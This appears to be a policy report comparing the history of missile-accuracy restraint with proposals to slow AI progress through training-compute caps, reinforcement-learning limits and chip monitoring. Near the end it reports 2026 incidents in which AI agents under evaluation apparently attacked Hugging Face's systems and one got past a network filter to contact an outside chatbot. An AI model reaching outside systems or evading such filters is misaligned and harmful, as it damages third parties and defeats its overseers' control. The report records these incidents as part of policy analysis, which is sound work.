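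The moratorium is a policy, so a president can end it. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing, although his energy secretary said soon afterwards the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### Uninventing accuracy

*Inventing Accuracy* claims that "accuracy can be uninvented", and its epilogue extends the idea to the bomb. MacKenzie meant that a working technology depends on skills, factories and organisations as well as information. Those can vanish even though the information will survive in thousands of libraries.

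MacKenzie and Spinardi developed the argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), so people can't transfer it fully through documents. Learning it usually takes a teacher or a long period of trial and error.

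Their evidence starts with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about three experienced theorists and a similar number of younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits five lectures that contained the basic idea of the bomb. But within three years of its planning, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks and set them off almost simultaneously at many points.

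The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed in later decades still described their work as partly an art. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One of those interviewed had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found he could not capture what he knew. Manufacturing also depended on skill. Workers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding it, and no instrument they had tried could check this as well as the human eye.

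Other countries' programmes provided a third kind of evidence. Britain and the Soviet Union both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but they had to solve many problems again, even though the Soviet Union had detailed help from the spy Klaus Fuchs. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the two countries' work was closer to reinvention than to copying.

If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with these skills would die without successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that nuclear weapons would, in this qualified sense, have been uninvented. A government that wanted them back could find the old documents but would have to relearn much of the skill. The Independent reported that the task would be "much harder than commonly thought".

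A later American case supports this on a small scale. When the United States refurbished the 100-kiloton Trident warhead in the 2000s, workers could not at first remake a secret material code-named Fogbank. Few records of the process survived, and most of the people who knew it had left. The rebuilt process failed until engineers discovered that it depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern methods removed. The original workers had not recorded this because they had not known it. The laboratories did recover the material after a costly delay, with the help of many people who still worked on warheads.

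MacKenzie and Spinardi gave reasons not to exaggerate the effect of losing tacit knowledge. People who rebuild a weapon know that it can work, which their predecessors did not. They can also draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering, and there may be simpler designs that need less skill. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex. A country that wanted disarmament to last would also have to dismantle the institutions and supplies, and change what the weapons mean to people.

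Missile guidance seems easier to uninvent than the bomb in some respects, because the finest instruments had few buyers besides missile programs and were hard to make even with their designers' help. If orders had stopped for 40 years, a new team with the drawings would probably have taken a long time to match the old performance. A flight-test ban would have contributed to this loss of skill by removing the reason to train people to interpret test flights.

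The pause in accuracy improvements since 1990 has not made engineers forget how to build the old instruments, because work on guidance and test flights never stopped. Forgetting would also matter less now. Satellite navigation has made accuracy of about ten metres routine for conventional weapons, so a country that could no longer build floated gyroscopes could try to hit a silo using satellite guidance instead, if it was willing to depend on satellites.

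## What does the case suggest about halting AI capability trends?

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had studied why Moore's law held. The law is a forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will double every year or two, and it is the best-documented case of an industry turning a technical forecast into a plan. AI systems run on the chips it describes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used it as the template for his claim that technology as a whole advances exponentially towards superhuman intelligence, as Fisher and Severini show in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

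### From an observation to an industry plan

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, published his forecast in 1965. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon among them, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore plotted this number for the previous few years on a graph with five points, found that it had doubled annually, and predicted chips with 65,000 components by 1975.

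In 1975 Moore changed the rate to a doubling about every two years. He later recalled that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the forecast then. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months. Moore's law looks like a single regular pattern partly because Moore and others kept adjusting it.

Competition made the forecast hard to ignore. Around 1980, most American makers of memory chips tried to use next-generation techniques in their 64K chips. Their chips came out almost two years after those of Japanese firms that had simply improved the previous design, and the American firms lost most of the market. The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer also worried that aiming too high could be as damaging as aiming too low.

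In 1994 the American chip makers' trade association published a roadmap with Moore's law as its baseline. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat this as an example of a forecast that usefully coordinated an industry. They quote Moore's own remark that such a pattern "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms expect to fall behind if they leave the curve. (Language models drafted most of this RAND study, and RAND staff directed and checked the work.)

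In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that chip makers needed a shared target because many firms supply the tools and materials for a chip, and a change to one step affects the others. All of them have to plan years ahead without seeing each other's plans. Mody cites the historian David Brock, who compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the leading institutions have agreed to keep in force. Mody says even chief executives feel locked in because they believe their competitors are. The writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view, that the trend comes from the materials and people can do little to speed it up or slow it down.

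Brock's view explains why progress in chips was so regular, but physics also helped. For decades, smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, so almost everyone who bought electronics gained from the trend. Greater accuracy made missiles more expensive and was useful mainly against silos and bunkers. AI developers also sell to ordinary customers, so Moore's law is probably a closer precedent for AI than missile accuracy.

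### What AI laboratories plan by

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), using ten times as much computation, or compute, in training tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. This "scaling law" has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, and developers and investors use it to guide major spending decisions. Like Draper's promises to the Air Force, it gives sponsors a reason to pay for something that doesn't exist yet.

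A scaling law relates performance to compute and does not include time, so performance rises steadily over the years only if people keep supplying more compute or learn to use it better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and the compute that algorithms need for the same result falls to about a third. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year.

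If performance rises by a fixed amount k for every tenfold increase in effective compute E, then

performance = s + k log₁₀ E

where s is a constant. The table shows how fast performance would rise if some of the growth factors stopped.

| | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace of progress compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 11.25 times | 100% |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 4.5 times | 62% |
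| Compute for each training run stops growing | 3 times | 45% |
| Compute and algorithms both stop improving | none | 0% |

On these figures, growth in spending accounts for a little over a third of the trend. The true share is probably larger, because the calculation treats the three factors as independent. People who improve algorithms need salaries and chips for their experiments, so a fall in spending would slow them too.

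Much of this spending depends on what people expect. Genewein and colleagues write that human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), has become "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a loop in which expected productivity supports company valuations and new data centres, and firms then automate more to justify the spending. The argument is conceptual, but the loop closely resembles the stages by which a forecast of missile accuracy became a missile programme.

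Belief in inevitability also puts pressure on people who dislike the result to take part. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who accepts that transformative AI is coming has a strong reason to get there first. Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race partly because it would happen without him (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Managers who disliked mechanisation reasoned the same way about their competitors.

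There is less evidence that laboratories set their targets by published timelines. The large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted the year before. Engineers can't use such an unstable forecast as a specification, although it can attract investors.

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress is the research organisation METR's estimate of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The trend looks more like a record of what companies managed to build than a plan they followed, because it should have been steadier if developers had all been aiming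 at the old rate, as supercomputer designers did.

That could change, because developers often train towards whatever others measure. Sarma and colleagues describe how MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, became much less useful as scores rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023 and then bunched together. They also suggest that governments reconsider their plans when AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If budgets depend on such a threshold, companies will have another reason to reach it.

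### The case that the trends are real

Belief in AI progress can help fund a training run, but it doesn't make the resulting model perform well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes the long record of the scaling laws as a sign that they reflect basic properties of how neural networks learn. If so, more compute improves any developer's models, regardless of the developer's doctrine or how persuasive its founder is. Better gyroscopes had a weaker effect on missile accuracy, because once one source of error was reduced, another soon caused most of the remaining miss.

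Algorithms have also improved for more than a decade, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This resembles the "technology creep" that Shapley saw in weapons. But AI's small gains quickly become useful to customers, whereas demand for more accurate missiles depended on a theory of nuclear war. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year since 2023, depending on the study. They also describe AI systems that converted a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

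Demand for AI is also broad. Sarma and colleagues call the early adoption of AI tools historically unprecedented, though they find less evidence that the tools have become deeply integrated into the economy. If one company or government lost interest, many other buyers would remain. By contrast, the Air Force was nearly the only customer for the most accurate guidance instruments until the Navy joined it.

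There is some evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, but it is dated. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks when using AI tools from early 2025, although they thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Later systems are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. As with aircraft navigation systems, whose error stayed at a mile per hour of flight, a technical gain was not enough when the developer could find a better use for its resources.

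AI progress seems to depend less on belief than missile accuracy did. Expectations mainly affect its speed, because they determine how much investors will spend ahead of revenue. If investors lost confidence, customers would probably still pay for some improvement, so doubt alone would not halt progress.

### Limiting the size of training runs

A factory could build missiles without test-flying any, but a large AI training run produces the model itself. Capping the size of training runs is therefore more like banning the manufacture of large missiles than banning their test flights.

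Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose such a cap in a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The cap is deliberately below the compute developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. The draft also limits post-training (further training of an existing model) and research that would make the caps ineffective.

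Inspectors would enforce the caps by tracking chips. The agreement would require any group of more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the upper limit is

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The same chips would reach the lower limit in about a week. Someone with a single hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore do some unapproved training but would struggle to exceed the cap. Someone with a hundred such clusters would be more dangerous if they could make them work together.

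Scher and colleagues cite nuclear test bans among their precedents. The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American laboratories still designed Trident II's 475-kiloton warhead under this limit, because they could test at reduced yield and calculate how the warhead would perform at full yield. AI developers can likewise experiment on small models and use scaling laws to predict how a large one would perform. But the treaty still allowed factories to build the large warhead, whereas a cap on training would stop developers from making the large model.

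### Limiting reinforcement learning or evaluation

Reinforcement learning is the part of AI development most like a series of flight tests. A model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Each attempt both tests the model and contributes a little to making it. Developers use this method to train models to work through long problems and act as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

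A limit on reinforcement learning could slow the growth of these abilities without stopping the training of other kinds of model, but it would be hard to check from outside. During much of the process, the chips run the model on tasks, as they do for customers, so an inspector would have to establish whether the results were used to update the weights. The inspector would also have to look at fairly small projects, because a company could start from a capable model that someone else had already trained.

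Limits on evaluation would do the least to freeze AI capabilities. An evaluation runs a finished model on set tasks to find out what it can do, so it is the most obvious counterpart to a flight test. But a developer who gave up evaluations could still sell the model. Customers would soon discover much of what it could do, and the developer could learn from their successes and complaints. The US Air Force couldn't learn from ordinary use in this way, because it kept its missiles in their silos.

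MacKenzie's argument that untested missiles would discourage a first strike also applies poorly to AI, because most people who use AI can check an answer or ask again. The programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether the tools were helping them, and this did not put them off. Doubt would matter more to a general who wanted to use AI in a surprise attack, or to a company that planned to hand its research over to AI agents.

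A ban on evaluation could even make things worse, because governments and outsiders would know less about dangerous abilities while companies kept learning from how people use their systems. Limiting reinforcement learning would be a better way to slow agents, and capping training runs would be a better way to stop larger models, but neither would restrict every way of improving an existing system.

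### Why a cap on compute wears out

Better algorithms make a fixed compute cap steadily less effective. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs D times as much compute as the cap allows, and the requirement falls by a factor of g a year, the cap holds for

t = ln D / ln g years

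With a hundredfold margin, the cap would last 4.2 years if g is 3, and 13 or 14 months if g is 60. The same progress would help people with small hidden clusters. The 16 chips that need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP could match that run's result in nine days if efficiency tripled every year for four years.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to limit AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and a state might struggle to recruit the leading ones secretly because there are few of them. He notes that developers could also get round a cap by spreading one training run over many small clusters or letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. These methods would serve as substitutes, as centrifuges, aircraft and space rockets would have under a ban on flight tests.

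But the estimates of algorithmic progress may overstate how much capability would grow under a cap on compute. Economists usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Their model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this model is wrong because most algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. In its extreme example, capability can't exceed T², however good the algorithms become, so if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too.

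This makes a cap look considerably stronger, but the same appendix gives a reason for caution. Researchers have concentrated on large runs because companies could afford them. Under a lasting limit, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do now. Missile engineers made a similar shift when they improved the Trident's fuze instead of its guidance. The evidence doesn't settle how quickly AI researchers would find such algorithms, and this could change the length of the delay by several years.

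A cap would also come too late for any dangerous model that already existed. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of a few chips could run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Those five include algorithmic progress and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

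MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about "uninventing" a weapon applies poorly to a finished model, because anyone with the file and suitable chips can use it without its makers' skill. It applies somewhat better to training the next one. Running a training project with thousands of chips presumably requires skills that people learn from each other, and those could fade after a long halt. Losing them would be less of an obstacle to resuming if AI systems could do the research themselves.

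### The two cases side by side

The comparison below uses American missile programmes before 1990, since the evidence about their sponsors is best.

| | Missile accuracy | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two armed services, with a small group of laboratories and firms | Several large companies and their investors, and governments, above all in the United States and China |
| Buyers | The US government, and later Britain | Businesses, governments and the public |
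| Visibility of tests | Satellites and radar can detect a full-range launch | Large data centres are visible, but what the chips are doing is not; small runs are easy to hide |
| Substitutes for the restricted activity | Bench tests, aircraft and space rockets; poor substitutes for re-entry | Better algorithms, distributed training and longer computation for each answer |
| Value without proof | Low for a first strike, much higher for retaliation | High for most uses, because people can try a model and check the result |
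| Copying the finished product | Needs factories and skilled workers | Needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them |

In almost every row of the table, missiles look easier to restrain than AI, yet governments never agreed to limit missile accuracy. The main feature that makes AI easier to restrain is its chip supply. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands at once. Guidance engineers also depended on specialised suppliers, but counting gyroscopes would not have let treaty negotiators verify accuracy.

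The number of sponsors probably matters most. The Navy's missile office could refuse a star tracker for years because it controlled the only submarine missile programme in the country. No single office has that power over AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else reached the same point.

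### What other authors take from arms control

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, surveyed cases of abandoned or delayed technology in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because histories barely mention weapons that nobody built. Examples from missile history include the steerable version of the Soviet R-36M2 warhead and a Trident warhead, designed for ten-metre accuracy, that Congress refused to fund.

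His survey also suggests that AI did not develop at a natural pace. Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, may have arrived decades late because early funding and computer hardware favoured a different approach. This supports MacKenzie's view that institutions can substantially change when a technology arrives, but it doesn't show that they could have kept neural networks out of use indefinitely.

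Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. Three conditions helped in past cases: one institution owned the technology, the public disliked it, and developers had to work for a long time before they had a profitable product. He finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI. Missile guidance met at least two of them, since the armed services controlled it and unfinished ICBMs earned no profit, yet its accuracy improved for thirty years. The conditions seem to make restraint possible without making it likely.

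Other authors use arms control mainly to think about verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale training would raise problems that nuclear inspectors have managed before. The preparation includes developing chip-based monitoring that states would accept and building a first version of the inspection system. This is encouraging for rules on large data centres, but less so for limits on algorithms, which involve ideas more than equipment.

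*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main analogy, partly because deterrence gives AI researchers shared intuitions, with the caveat that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. The analogy's familiarity makes the argument easier to follow but is not evidence that nuclear lessons apply to AI.

Maas and researchers who study verification draw lessons from technological restraint and nuclear arms control, and Scher and colleagues compare training limits with nuclear test bans. This report adds three inferences from the missile history: that missile flight tests are a closer comparison, that evaluation is the weakest place to intervene, and that MacKenzie's theory can be used to estimate how much of the AI trend depends on expectations.

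### Restraint in 2026

Two leading AI companies paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

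OpenAI stopped more work after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model.

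The pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals. But the companies stopped because they had lost control of particular systems, not to end the rise in capability. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after its largest run resumed. The nearest missile precedent is an urgent repair programme, like the one for Minuteman II's faulty guidance, rather than President Carter's quota.

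ICBM tests ended in a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, but the incidents show that an AI agent under evaluation can reach real computers and do damage. A company may have to limit tests because the tests themselves are dangerous. These limits protect outsiders but, for the reasons given above, are unlikely to stop AI capabilities from improving for long.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many AI scenarios extrapolate technical trends and ignore how people will respond to them. The expectation of advanced AI could itself produce opposition and sudden political change before the technology arrives. In the missile case, according to MacKenzie, belief in an unstoppable trend discouraged critics. If Jedlička is right, the same belief could also alarm people into acting, provided they think action can still work.

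On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The evaluators would let outsiders see more of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, but would not limit their pace.

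The White House did not want a limit either. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. The American and Soviet governments also found it easier to warn each other of missile tests than to limit them.
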